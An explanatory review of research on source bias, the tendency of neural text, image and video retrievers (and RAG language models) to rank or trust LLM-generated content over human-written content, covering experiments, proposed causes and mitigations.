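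Keyword methods score a passage by the query words it contains, with more weight for rare words. They mostly favoured human-written passages. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because people also wrote the queries, so the queries share more vocabulary with human-written passages. However, BM25, the standard keyword method, showed no preference at rank 1 when ChatGPT had rewritten SciFact.

Using a keyword method at the first stage doesn't keep the bias out of the final ranking either. Many search systems use a fast retriever to pick candidates and a slower model, called a re-ranker, to order them. When the re-ranker monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results on SciFact, Relative Δ for Llama 2's rewrites fell from +23.9 to −67.3. With MiniLM as the re-ranker instead, it fell to −42.2.

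### Sixteen collections

*Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 16 datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. Llama 2 again did all the rewriting. Averaged over ten neural models and all the datasets, Relative Δ at rank 1 was −29.7, so about 57% of the relevant first results were generated. Relative Δ was negative in 142 of the 160 model-dataset combinations. The main exception was HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, where the average across the ten models was +1.9.

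One dataset contains only news from November 2023 to January 2024, to ensure that Llama 2 had not already learned the test material. The neural average on this dataset was −39.3, so prior exposure does not seem to explain the bias, although the dataset has only 80 queries.

BM25 averaged +22.0, but most of that comes from three datasets that share the same passages from Microsoft's MS MARCO collection, where its values range from +72 to +109. On the other 13 datasets it averaged +5.3, and on five of those it ranked generated passages higher. Keyword search is therefore much less biased than neural search on average, but it does not consistently favour human writing.

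The bias measured on any one dataset depends heavily on how the language model rewrote the passages. For Cocktail, the team rewrote SciFact with a new prompt that specified the format of the answer. Relative Δ went from +23.9 in the earlier study to +1.1 for BM25, from −25.5 to +1.5 for Contriever, and from −45.3 to −53.3 for TAS-B. The consistent direction of the bias across many datasets is better evidence than its size on any one of them.

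The paper also reports that more accurate neural models are more biased, with a correlation of −0.80 between average accuracy and average Relative Δ. The averages in its results tables give a somewhat weaker correlation, about −0.66. Both correlations are based on ten models whose average Relative Δ varies little, from −25.1 to −36.0. A comparison of four sizes of BERT adds some support, since the larger models were both more accurate and more biased.

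In these experiments, a human-written passage competes with a generated near-copy of itself. Their scores are close, so even a tiny bonus for generated text can decide which ranks first. The results do not show that a generated page would outrank a more relevant human-written one. Most competing pages on the open web differ in content, so the bias would probably change fewer rankings there.

### ΔNDSR and a broader range of retrievers

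Relative Δ leaves out irrelevant results, although people see those too. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses ΔNDSR@5, which is based on the source of the top five results, whether or not they are relevant. The result at rank i has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i), so the five weights are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431 and 0.387, which add up to 2.949. ΔNDSR@5 is the human-written share of that total minus the generated share. It ranges from −1, if all five are generated, to +1, if all five are human-written.

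Suppose the results at ranks 1, 3 and 5 are generated and those at ranks 2 and 4 are human-written. The generated share is (1 + 0.5 + 0.387)/2.949 = 0.64, and the human-written share is (0.631 + 0.431)/2.949 = 0.36. ΔNDSR@5 is therefore 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

The two measures can disagree. If a relevant human-written passage comes first and four irrelevant generated ones follow, the query counts in favour of human writing in Relative Δ at rank 1, but its ΔNDSR@5 is −0.32. The measures also use different scales, so researchers can't compare their values directly.

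Huang and colleagues tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail datasets. The five trained on queries paired with passages labelled relevant (relevance supervision) favoured generated passages in all 70 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the differences were statistically significant, but the effect was often modest. DRAGON, for example, averaged about −0.10, meaning generated passages took about 55% of the weighted places in its top five.

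Another five were general-purpose embedding models, which developers train for many tasks besides search. Their results varied widely. GTE favoured generated passages on 13 of the 14 datasets, whereas BCE favoured human-written ones on 12, with a value of +0.642 on a set of climate claims. Three retrievers trained without relevance labels also gave mixed results. Source bias is therefore not inherent to neural retrieval. Huang and colleagues trace much of it to relevance supervision, which the next section covers.

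The rewrites in Cocktail are often shorter than the originals, so the team also checked whether length could explain the results. Lengthening the generated passages without changing their meaning changed the size of the bias but not its direction. The retrievers in this study date from 2020 to 2024, and all the generated text comes from Llama 2. Newer embedding models may behave differently, especially as the older general-purpose ones already give conflicting results, and text from newer generators may have a different effect.

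### Making matching images

In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in image search, where the query is a sentence and the results are pictures. They used two photograph collections, Flickr30k and COCO, which have five human-written captions per photograph. Image generators were poor at making a new version of a photograph without changing its content, so the team generated new images from the captions.

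A single caption leaves out much of a scene, so the team used GPT-3.5 to merge all five captions into one description. They then used Stable Diffusion XL to generate several candidate images from it, a step they call over-sampling, and kept the one whose CLIP embedding was closest to the original photograph's. The table compares this method with simpler ones. The last column is the change in a retriever's NDCG for its top five results when generated images replace the photographs, so a smaller number means a better match.

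| Method | Similarity to photograph | Change in retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| One caption | 0.53 | 10.8 |
| Merged caption | 0.53 | 3.7 |
| Merged caption, starting from the photograph | 0.55 | 7.2 |
| Merged caption, over-sampling and selection | 0.65 | 1.4 |

Merging the captions produced most of the improvement in the retrieval score, and selection produced most of the improvement in similarity. A similarity of 0.65 still allows considerable visible differences.

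Five people with master's degrees then saw a caption, the photograph and the generated image, and chose the one more relevant to the caption:

| Collection | Photograph | Generated image | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | 46.25% | 13.75% | 40% |
| COCO | 45.35% | 12.15% | 42.5% |

People therefore preferred the photograph more than three times as often as the generated image. A retriever that matched these preferences would usually rank the photograph higher.

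### How image retrievers ranked the pairs

Most of the retrievers did the opposite. The first two columns of figures give the share of Flickr30k queries for which the matching photograph or its generated counterpart ranked first. The last two give Relative Δ based on NDCG at rank 1. Some of the published Relative Δ values differ by about a point from those calculated from the paper's printed scores.

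| Retriever | Photograph first | Generated image first | Relative Δ, Flickr30k | Relative Δ, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE | 26.4% | 32.0% | −17.8 | −13.5 |
| NAAF | 21.9% | 27.8% | −23.6 | −1.1 |
| FLAVA | 8.9% | 61.3% | −148.9 | −72.8 |
| ALIGN | 35.8% | 41.6% | −14.6 | −12.4 |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8% | 39.8% | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| ViLT | 28.6% | 32.7% | −13.4 | −11.5 |

On Flickr30k, FLAVA ranked the generated image first about seven times as often as the photograph, although it scored only slightly higher on generated images than on photographs when it searched each source separately (41.6 against 38.7). This would happen if FLAVA raised the relevance scores of all generated images by a similar amount. The other models were much less biased. BEIT-3 ranked generated images and photographs first almost equally often, though it slightly favoured generated images across the top three results.

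Of the three models the team tested on each source separately, BEIT-3 was also the most accurate and FLAVA the least. So the finding from text that more accurate models are more biased doesn't seem to extend to images, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

Unlike the text experiments, the image experiments gave the generator a description that included the search query, because the captions in Flickr30k and COCO also serve as queries. The generated images may therefore show little beyond what the captions mention, while a photograph also contains background that nobody described. This closer match to the query could explain some of the generated images' advantage. People usually judged the photograph at least as relevant, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out for the retrievers. A cleaner test would use queries written by people who had seen only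 the photograph, and would not give those queries to the generator.

### Generated images in the training data

Xu and colleagues retrained VSE on Flickr30k several times, each time replacing a larger share of the photographs with generated counterparts while keeping the number of examples the same. As that share grew, the bias towards generated images increased on both Flickr30k and COCO, which was not used in training, and accuracy on photographs gradually fell.

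The team warns of a vicious cycle in which search engines make generated images more visible, developers then collect more of them as training data, and the next generation of retrievers ranks them even higher. The experiment supports the last step, but whether a higher search rank leads to more generated images in training sets would depend on how developers collect and filter their data.

### Penalising the bias

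The same team added a penalty to VSE's training objective. Each caption in the training data had a photograph and its generated counterpart. If the retriever gave the generated image a higher relevance score, the difference between the two scores could be added to the training loss. A setting called β determined how often this happened, so a β of 50% applied the penalty to about half of those pairs.

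| β | Relative Δ, Flickr30k | Relative Δ, COCO | Score on photographs alone, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | −10.4 | −13.5 | 30.6 |
| 50% | −1.4 | −1.4 | 33.4 |
| 60% | +31.4 | +45.4 | 33.2 |
| 100% | +129.2 | +154.4 | 33.2 |

At 50%, the bias almost disappeared, and VSE became slightly better at finding photographs. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to training in distinguishing very similar images. But raising β by just ten points produced a clear preference for photographs, and at 100% VSE rarely ranked a generated image first. The penalty stops once the photograph has the higher score, so it does not directly reward a large gap. VSE may have overshot because it learned to recognise generated images and lower their scores in general.

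### The "additional information" account

To find the cause of the bias, Xu and colleagues compared VSE's embeddings of generated images before and after training with the penalty. For each image, they subtracted one embedding from the other to get the change, p. The embeddings were widely scattered, as expected for pictures of different things, but the changes clustered together. The penalty had therefore altered the embeddings of very different generated images in a similar way.

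The team concludes that generated images cause the encoder to add information to their embeddings that raises the relevance score. They describe this information as invisible to people and largely independent of what the picture shows, and compare it to a watermark. To test this, they reversed the changes and added −p to the embeddings of photographs in the original retriever. Relative Δ on Flickr30k went from −10.4 to +17.9, so the photographs now ranked higher.

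This account fits both the idea of a uniform bonus and the evidence from earlier sections that networks can easily separate generated images from photographs. But the test gives it limited support. The penalty trained the retriever to lower the scores of generated images, so p lowers scores, and reversing it should raise the score of almost any image. The clustering is also ambiguous, because training with the penalty may have shifted all embeddings in a similar way. Calculating the same changes for photographs would show whether they are specific to generated images.

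### Generated video

Video is harder to test because generated clips match their originals less well. *Generative Ghost* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used MSR-VTT, a collection of 10,000 video clips with 20 captions each. GPT-4 merged each clip's captions, and two open generators, CogVideoX and OpenSora, produced counterparts for the 1,000 test clips from the text alone. OpenSora also made one set from the text plus a frame of the real clip, and another from the text plus the clip's first half. As with images, the generators' input included the captions of the clips that the searches were meant to find.

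The generated clips were easier to find. The retriever ALPRO ranked the right clip first for 24.1% of queries when it searched only real clips, and for 37.0% when it searched only clips OpenSora generated from text. Source bias might therefore not explain all of the generated clips' advantage in a mixed collection.

The team corrects for this by estimating the mixed ranking that would result from simply interleaving the two separate rankings. A real clip ranked third among real clips would land fifth or sixth, and a generated clip ranked first among generated clips would land first or second. They calculate Relative Δ for this ranking and subtract it from the actual value to get Normalized Δ.

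For the first result, the hypothetical value equals the Relative Δ of the two separate scores. ALPRO's scores of 24.1 and 37.0 give −42.2. In the actual mixed ranking, a real clip came first for 10.8% of queries and a generated one for 24.5%, a Relative Δ of −77.6. Normalized Δ is therefore −77.6 − (−42.2) = −35.4, less than half the uncorrected figure. The same correction makes little difference to the text and image results above. For example, it would change ANCE's −47.0 on SciFact to about −41.

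In the table, the first number in each cell is Normalized Δ for the first result. The second number is the average of that value and the corresponding values for the median and mean rank, so it reflects the whole list.

| Retriever | CogVideoX, text | OpenSora, text | OpenSora, text and frame | OpenSora, text and half the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPRO | −53.0 / +0.9 | −35.4 / +7.1 | −74.3 / −23.6 | −64.1 / −23.7 |
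| Frozen in Time | −83.9 / −33.7 | −64.9 / −18.5 | −58.5 / −22.3 | −67.9 / −39.3 |
| InternVideo | −34.9 / −14.7 | +34.7 / −19.6 | +62.0 / −8.1 | +45.9 / −8.9 |

The paper's results are more mixed than the clear preference for generated videos it reports. ALPRO and Frozen in Time favoured generated clips for the first result in every set, but on the two sets made from text alone, ALPRO's combined value was close to zero or slightly in favour of real clips. InternVideo, the most accurate of the three on real clips, put real clips first more often than generated ones in all three OpenSora sets, although generated clips did better over its full list.

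Two further tests on OpenSora's text-based clips suggest that motion explains InternVideo's unusual results. Shuffling the frames of both real and generated clips reduced InternVideo's Normalized Δ for the first result from +34.7 to −3.0. With only one frame of each clip, its uncorrected Relative Δ fell from +19.6 to −57.8. Gao, Pang and colleagues note that real clips have richer movement, which InternVideo may have used to match them to queries. The other two retrievers became less biased with a single frame, so motion does not affect every model in the same way.

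Training on generated clips increased the bias here too. Fine-tuning on real clips alone raised Normalized Δ for the first result by 49 points. When generated clips replaced a fifth of the training set, Normalized Δ fell to about 40 points below its value before fine-tuning, 90 points lower than with real clips alone.

The team then fine-tuned InternVideo with a penalty similar to the one for images. The fine-tuned model still ranked the right real clip first for about 41% of queries in the mixed collection, but it never ranked the matching generated clip first. For OpenSora's text-based clips, the matching clip's median rank was 224th out of 2,000. Clips from CogVideoX, which had supplied none of the training clips, also fell in the rankings, but less far. The fine-tuning therefore replaced one bias with a much stronger one in the opposite direction. Dai, Zhou and colleagues point out that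 people who search may not care about the source if the content is good, whereas a platform that wants to reward human creators might choose to favour their work.

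## How training gives text retrievers a preference for generated passages

The retrievers that most consistently rank generated passages first are built on a pretrained language model such as BERT, then trained on queries paired with passages labelled relevant. This preference, known as source bias, might arise because the language model makes the retriever score predictable text higher, or because training on the labelled data creates it. Testing retrievers that have the language model but haven't yet been trained on labelled data can distinguish the two explanations.

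### The perplexity explanation

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a language model finds a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Language models tend to generate probable words, so their text usually has low perplexity. Huang and colleagues report that, measured with Qwen3-8B, the human-written passages in MS MARCO have an average perplexity of 15.0, and Llama 2's rewrites of them 11.1. The rewrites also had lower perplexity in the 11 other collections they checked.

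Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, argue that low perplexity makes retrievers overrate a passage. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at six temperatures, and higher temperatures produced less predictable text. The retriever ANCE gave the less predictable rewrites lower relevance scores. On each of three datasets, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8. Annotators who compared small samples of the rewrites with the originals almost always judged the two equally relevant.

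Because every passage in that comparison is generated, source alone can't explain the pattern. But temperature also affects word choice and perhaps how closely a rewrite follows the original, so something other than perplexity could be lowering the scores.

To separate perplexity from meaning, Wang and colleagues use an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the suspected cause and has no other route to the outcome. Their instrument is the passage's source. They first estimate how much lower the perplexity of generated passages is (β₁), then how much the relevance score changes per unit of that difference (β₂). Since source has only two values, the result comes down to a division:

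β₂ = average score gap between generated and human passages ÷ average perplexity gap between them.

For ANCE on the web-search dataset DL19, with rewrites made at temperature 0, both coefficients are −0.44. Generated passages therefore scored about (−0.44) × (−0.44) = 0.19 higher, and the method attributes the whole difference to perplexity.

That attribution assumes that source affects the score only through perplexity, an assumption Wang and colleagues state in an appendix. If a retriever scored generated passages higher because of their length or sentence structure, the calculation would give the same β₂. A negative β₂ shows that generated passages score higher and have lower perplexity, but not that the lower perplexity causes the higher scores.

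The estimates also vary more than expected from the argument. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and only one of those 10 was on SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers. On TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection, the estimates for ANCE and RoBERTa were positive, though not significantly so. Yet both retrievers ranked generated passages well above human ones there, with a Relative Δ of −33.6 and −48.1 for the top three results.

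### Why language modelling might produce the bias

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect the effect. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and its loss L₁ is lower when the words of a passage are more predictable. A retriever's loss L₂ is lower when the embeddings of a query and a relevant passage have a larger dot product, which is the relevance score. The theorem compares how the two losses respond to small changes in the passage's embedding d:

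∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d.

The symbol ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication. Because every entry of K is positive, a small change that makes the words more predictable also raises the relevance score.

The proof assumes that the query's embedding points in the same direction as the passage's, that the weights of the word-predicting layer are close to orthogonal, and that retrieval training leaves the link between encoder and word predictor intact. It also replaces the softmax, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, with a simple division. Applying the theorem to a rewrite further assumes that the rewrite is a small change to the original, which is doubtful when the whole passage has been reworded.

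As a check, the team measured how well several retrievers still predicted hidden words. Except for Contriever, the retrievers that predicted better also retrieved more accurately. This could help explain why accuracy and source bias sometimes rise together, although a retriever with a better language model could be more accurate for many reasons.

The derivation does not depend on human relevance labels, and Wang and colleagues call source bias an inherent issue in retrievers built on pretrained language models. If it is inherent, retrievers trained without such labels should already show it.

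### Comparing retrievers before and after training

Xion and Nejdl tested this with retrievers trained without relevance labels. Contriever learns from pieces of the same document, E5 from pairs of texts found on the web, and the two AugTriever models from automatically created queries. They compared each retriever with versions trained on MS MARCO, on the human-written passages of the test dataset, and on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages. The table gives Relative Δ for the first result. A negative value means that generated passages rank higher.

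| Retriever and test set | No labels | MS MARCO | Human-written passages | Rewritten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
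| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

When trained without labels, the retrievers have no common preference. Contriever favours human writing on both datasets, and E5 strongly favours generated passages on one and human passages on the other. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a pretrained language model is enough to produce the bias towards generated passages.

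After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight values are negative, indicating a preference for generated passages. Three of the eight moved towards human text, although Xion and Nejdl describe a consistent shift towards generated text. The preference for generated passages weakened for E5 on SciFact and AugTriever All on NQ320K, and AugTriever TQGen+ ended up slightly favouring human passages on NQ320K.

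Some of these values also come from retrievers that training made much less accurate. AugTriever TQGen+ ranked a relevant passage first for 46% of SciFact queries before MS MARCO training and for under 10% afterwards. Its value of −75.9 is based on 20 queries where it ranked a relevant generated passage first and 9 where it ranked a relevant human one first. Contriever is better evidence, because its MS MARCO version is the published one and is more accurate than the version trained without labels. The published E5, whose later training included MS MARCO and other datasets, also favours generated passages, with values of −22.7 on SciFact and −29.4 on NQ320K.

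### Retrievers trained on rewritten passages

The last two columns of the table compare retrievers trained on the same queries and labels, with only the wording of the passages changed. In all eight comparisons, training on rewritten passages produced a lower Relative Δ than training on the human-written originals. The largest difference was for Contriever on NQ320K, which scored +96.4 after training on the originals and −49.7 after training on the rewrites. AugTriever TQGen+ still favoured human passages on NQ320K after training on the rewrites, but much less than after training on the originals (+16.1 compared with +46.4).

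Xion and Nejdl conclude that the retrievers overfit to the style of their training text. However, the training and test passages come from the same collection, so the retrievers may also have learned particular passages. Training on rewrites from one collection and testing on another could separate the two effects.

Either way, the result matches what Xu and colleagues found when they trained an image retriever on generated images. Xion and Nejdl warn of a similar feedback loop, though they trained on fully rewritten collections rather than mixtures.

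### What relevance training changes

Huang and colleagues took three retrievers trained without labels and trained each on MS MARCO in the same way. They measured the change with ΔNDSR@5, which is negative when generated passages take more of the top five places. On MS MARCO, Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012, so training removed a clear preference for human writing without creating one for generated text. Averaged over all 14 datasets, Contriever's score fell from +0.02 to −0.07, E5's from −0.02 to −0.11, and SimCSE's from +0.17 to −0.09.

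Training shifted preferences towards generated text in 34 of 42 combinations of retriever and dataset. In the other eight, the retriever had favoured generated passages before training and favoured them less afterwards. The three exceptions in Xion and Nejdl's results follow the same pattern. Relevance training seems to replace preferences that vary widely between datasets with a more uniform and usually modest preference for generated passages.

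### Artifacts in the relevance labels

Human-written training data could produce this preference if the passages labelled relevant resemble generated text. Huang and colleagues compared the perplexity and inverse document frequency (IDF) of MS MARCO's labelled passages with those of the rest of the collection, from which developers draw negatives (examples of irrelevant passages). IDF is higher for words that occur in fewer documents. The differences below are in standard deviations.

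| Comparison | Perplexity | Median word rarity (IDF) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled relevant, compared with the rest | −0.214 | +0.047 |
| Generated, compared with human-written | −0.274 | +0.145 |

Passages labelled relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words, and generated passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. Both differences are small, especially in word rarity. Huang and colleagues suggest that passages labelled relevant tend to be polished and read like answers, while the rest of a web collection is more varied and less well edited. They call such properties artifacts because these properties separate relevant from irrelevant passages across the collection, regardless of the query.

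To see whether retrievers pick up this resemblance, the team compared two directions in embedding space. They subtracted the embedding of each human passage from that of its rewrite and averaged the differences to get a source direction. They did the same with relevant and irrelevant MS MARCO passages to get a relevance direction. The irrelevant passages were ones that BM25 had ranked in its top ten.

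Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine similarity within about 0.11 of zero 99.7% of the time. On most datasets, the source and relevance directions were more similar than that. They were also far more similar than when the team randomly swapped the human and generated labels within pairs. Rewriting a passage therefore tends to move its embedding in the direction that leads from irrelevant passages to relevant ones.

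This holds only on average. In the FEVER dataset, the changes for individual passages had a mean cosine similarity of 0.15 with the average direction, and for one passage the similarity was −0.22. The analysis also can't show that the shared component is superficial. If a language model makes a passage clearer, and people prefer clear passages as answers, part of the overlap may reflect a real improvement.

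### How contrastive training turns artifacts into scores

Most neural retrievers learn by contrastive training, in which the retriever must pick out the relevant passage from a group that also contains negatives. With enough data and an unrestricted scoring function, the best score for passage d and query q is

s(q, d) = log [p_pos(d | q) / p_neg(d | q)] + C(q).

The numerator is the probability of drawing d as the relevant passage for q, and the denominator is the probability of drawing it as a negative. C(q) is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

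Huang and colleagues describe a passage by its meaning m and its artifacts a, which splits the score into two parts:

log [p_pos(m | q) / p_neg(m | q)] + log [p_pos(a | q, m) / p_neg(a | q, m)].

The second part is zero only if artifacts are equally common among relevant passages and negatives with the same meaning. Suppose that 60% of relevant passages and 40% of negatives are polished, whatever their meaning. A polished passage then gains log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and an unpolished one loses the same amount, a difference of 0.81. The polished passage therefore ranks first if the two mean the same, but the unpolished one still ranks first if its advantage in meaning is more than 0.81.

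The formula describes the best possible scoring function, though, and a real network may learn something different. It also doesn't identify which artifacts matter.

### Changing the negatives

If this explanation is right, the bias should shrink when relevant passages and negatives come from the same pool. Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with different negatives. The figures are averages over 14 datasets, and a higher NDCG@5 means better retrieval.

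| Negatives used in training | ΔNDSR@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages for other queries in the batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Relevant passages for other queries, chosen by BM25 | −0.023 | 0.478 |
| Batch negatives plus hard negatives from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Hard negatives from the whole collection only | −0.109 | 0.487 |

Hard negatives are passages that a search system ranks highly although nobody has labelled them relevant. The second row is a control in which BM25 also picks passages that resemble the query, but only from those labelled relevant to some other query. The bias stayed low, so which passages are in the pool seems to matter more than whether search is used to choose the negatives.

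This is the strongest evidence that relevance labels contribute to source bias, because it changes the suspected cause while keeping the model and training procedure nearly the same. It doesn't show that perplexity and word rarity are the artifacts responsible. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the pool also changes the topics of the negatives and the number of relevant passages treated as irrelevant.

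The labels don't explain all of the preference either. The retriever in the first row still favoured generated passages on TREC-COVID, at −0.182. Its average is close to zero partly because positive and negative values cancel out. The average size of the preference, ignoring sign, fell by about half, from 0.099 with the standard mixture to 0.050.

### The effect of length

To check whether retrievers favoured generated passages only because they were shorter, Huang and colleagues used another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to produce versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the human passages, depending on the collection. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured the generated versions in 64 of 70 retriever-dataset pairs.

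But the preference became much weaker. Averaged over the five retrievers and all the datasets, ΔNDSR@5 went from −0.105 to −0.047. The new versions were longer than the originals, so this comparison may overcorrect for length. The switch to another generator may also have changed the style. Length probably accounts for a substantial part of the measured bias, but a test with passages of equal length would give a better estimate.

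### How the perplexity findings fit together

Huang and colleagues also correlated perplexity with the five retrievers' scores across about 57.6 million query-passage pairs. The correlations ranged from −0.033 to −0.021, much weaker than the −0.8 in Wang and colleagues' temperature experiment.

The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues correlated averages over many rewrites at a few temperatures, while Huang and colleagues correlated individual passages on all sorts of subjects. Averaging removes the differences between individual passages, so even a trend with a shallow slope can give a correlation close to −1. In Huang and colleagues' data, a passage's subject affects its score far more than its style does.

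The small correlations suggest that perplexity has little effect on its own. If the relationship were causal and linear, the perplexity gap of 0.274 standard deviations on MS MARCO would raise a rewrite's score by less than 0.01 standard deviations. This estimate is rough because differences in content could hide a stronger effect.

Comparing each human passage with its own rewrite avoids most differences in content. Xion and Nejdl attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever's encoder and measured how predictable each version was to that retriever. They then counted how often the more predictable version also got the higher relevance score. If predictability played no role, this would happen about 50% of the time.

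The results were near or below 50% for every tested version of Contriever and E5. On SciFact, the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO reached only 46.1%, although it ranks generated passages first more often on that dataset. BERT's word-predicting layer was made for the original encoder and may give poor estimates after the encoder is retrained, but this is less of a concern because Wang and colleagues used a similar combination and found that perplexity stayed relatively low.

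These findings suggest that perplexity is one marker of the style that retrievers prefer, rather than the main cause of the preference. In the temperature experiment, scores fell as rewrites became less predictable, but any feature that changes with temperature could have caused the drop.

### What remains unexplained

Xion and Nejdl end by asking why some human-written training sets push retrievers towards generated text and others don't. In their experiments, training on human-written NQ320K made retrievers strongly prefer human passages. Huang and colleagues tested DPR, a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the dataset from which NQ320K is derived. DPR favoured generated passages on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263.

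Differences in training negatives may explain part of the conflict. Developers of retrievers like DPR commonly use hard negatives, whereas Xion and Nejdl describe a standard contrastive objective and mention no hard negatives. If their only negatives were passages relevant to other queries, the artifact explanation would predict little bias, not a value as high as +96.4. That value might reflect the retriever's familiarity with the passages. Training one retriever on NQ320K with each kind of negative, then testing it on other collections, would help settle this.

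Retrievers trained without labels also show large preferences that remain unexplained. E5's preference was −117.2 on one dataset and +51.0 on the other before it was trained on any relevance labels. Huang and colleagues describe relevance supervision as a plausible contributor to source bias rather than its sole cause.

Keyword methods involve no neural training, so their preferences need a different explanation. An earlier paper by the same team, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), finds that these methods favour passages whose mix of words most closely matches that of the queries. If so, a keyword method could favour either human-written or generated passages, depending on who or what wrote the queries.

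### Remedies and their cost

Drawing negatives from passages labelled relevant to other queries reduces the bias at its apparent source. But it requires retraining the retriever, and average NDCG@5 falls from 0.493 to between 0.475 and 0.478.

CDC, the correction that Wang and colleagues propose, works on a finished retriever. It uses 128 training examples to estimate β₂, then subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each passage's score:

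corrected score = original score − β₂ × perplexity.

Because β₂ is usually negative, this raises scores more for less predictable passages. Across six retrievers and three datasets, retrieval quality changed by less than two points in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was BERT on TREC-COVID, where NDCG@3 fell from 53.7 to 45.9.

The right amount of correction is harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues estimated β₂ on DL19 and reused it on the other datasets. On TREC-COVID, all six retrievers still favoured generated passages after correction. On SCIDOCS, BERT, ANCE and TAS-B had almost no bias before correction, and CDC made them clearly favour human passages, with Relative Δ between +23 and +29. CDC can reduce the bias even if perplexity doesn't cause it, because perplexity differs between human and generated passages and so partly identifies the generated ones.

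Huang and colleagues instead remove the source direction from each passage's embedding. If v is the embedding and n is the source direction scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

v′ = v − (v · n)n.

They estimated n from 1,100 pairs drawn from other datasets, so the method doesn't require rewriting the passages being searched. Across five datasets and five retrievers, it left an average of 51.2% of the original bias, compared with 64.5% for CDC. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 cases when a newer model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the generated passages.

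Huang and colleagues do not report retrieval quality after this change. The source direction overlaps with the direction that separates relevant from irrelevant passages, so removing it could easily discard some useful information. Anyone who wants to use the method should first measure how much it reduces retrieval quality.

Another approach is to change the generator instead of the retriever. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train the language model so that retrievers no longer favour its passages (*LLM-SBM*, the code for their paper on mitigating source bias with LLM alignment). This doesn't change how the retriever handles human writing, so any harm is to the quality of the generated text. It can't help with passages already online or with those from generators whose developers don't adopt it, so a search engine would still need its own correction.

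## Generated passages in systems that answer from retrieved text

Many chatbots and search engines now write an answer from search results instead of only listing them. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), has four steps:

1. A user asks a question.
2. A retriever searches a collection, such as Wikipedia or the web, and returns a few passages.
3. The system puts these passages in a language model's prompt, along with the question.
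4. The language model writes an answer, sometimes citing the passages it used.

The source of a passage can matter at two of these steps. At step 2, source bias can affect which passages the retriever fetches. At step 4, the language model may rely more on a generated passage than on a human-written one in the same prompt.

### Three causes of wrong answers

Generated passages can lead to wrong answers in three ways. A passage may simply be false, in which case it would be just as misleading if a person had written it. The retrieved results may also become less diverse. If ten pages all derive from one chatbot answer, they share its mistakes and omissions, and they may displace pages that would have corrected them from the results. Finally, the language model may be biased towards generated text and use it over human writing that is equally well supported.

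To isolate the last cause, an experiment has to compare passages that make the same claims. Otherwise, a preference for generated passages might just reflect their accuracy.

### When two passages disagree

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested what language models do when a generated passage contradicts a retrieved one. They took questions from two standard collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For each question, the retriever Contriever fetched one Wikipedia passage of about 100 words, and a language model wrote a background passage of similar length from memory. The model then answered the question once with each passage.

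The team kept only the questions where exactly one of the two answers was right and each answer appeared word for word in its passage. They then gave the model both passages in random order. The figures below are the percentages of right answers when the same model wrote the generated passage and answered the question.

| Model | Natural Questions, generated passage right | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, generated passage right | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right |
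|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 | 94.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 | 94.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 | 92.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 21.5 | 81.2 | 22.2 |

When only the Wikipedia passage was correct, every model answered wrongly more than three-quarters of the time, although each had answered correctly when given that passage alone.

This experiment doesn't control for which passage is correct, and GPT-4's preference for generated passages hurt its accuracy less than the table suggests. In the Natural Questions cases, the generated passage was right 1,120 times and the retrieved one 763 times. Always following the generated passage would have given 59% right answers, and always following Wikipedia 41%. GPT-4 got about 61%. Its preference was reasonable on these questions, but it did little better than a rule that ignored what the passages said. On the web,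 where a generated page may come from a weaker model or a dishonest publisher, the same preference could do more harm.

### Similarity and completeness

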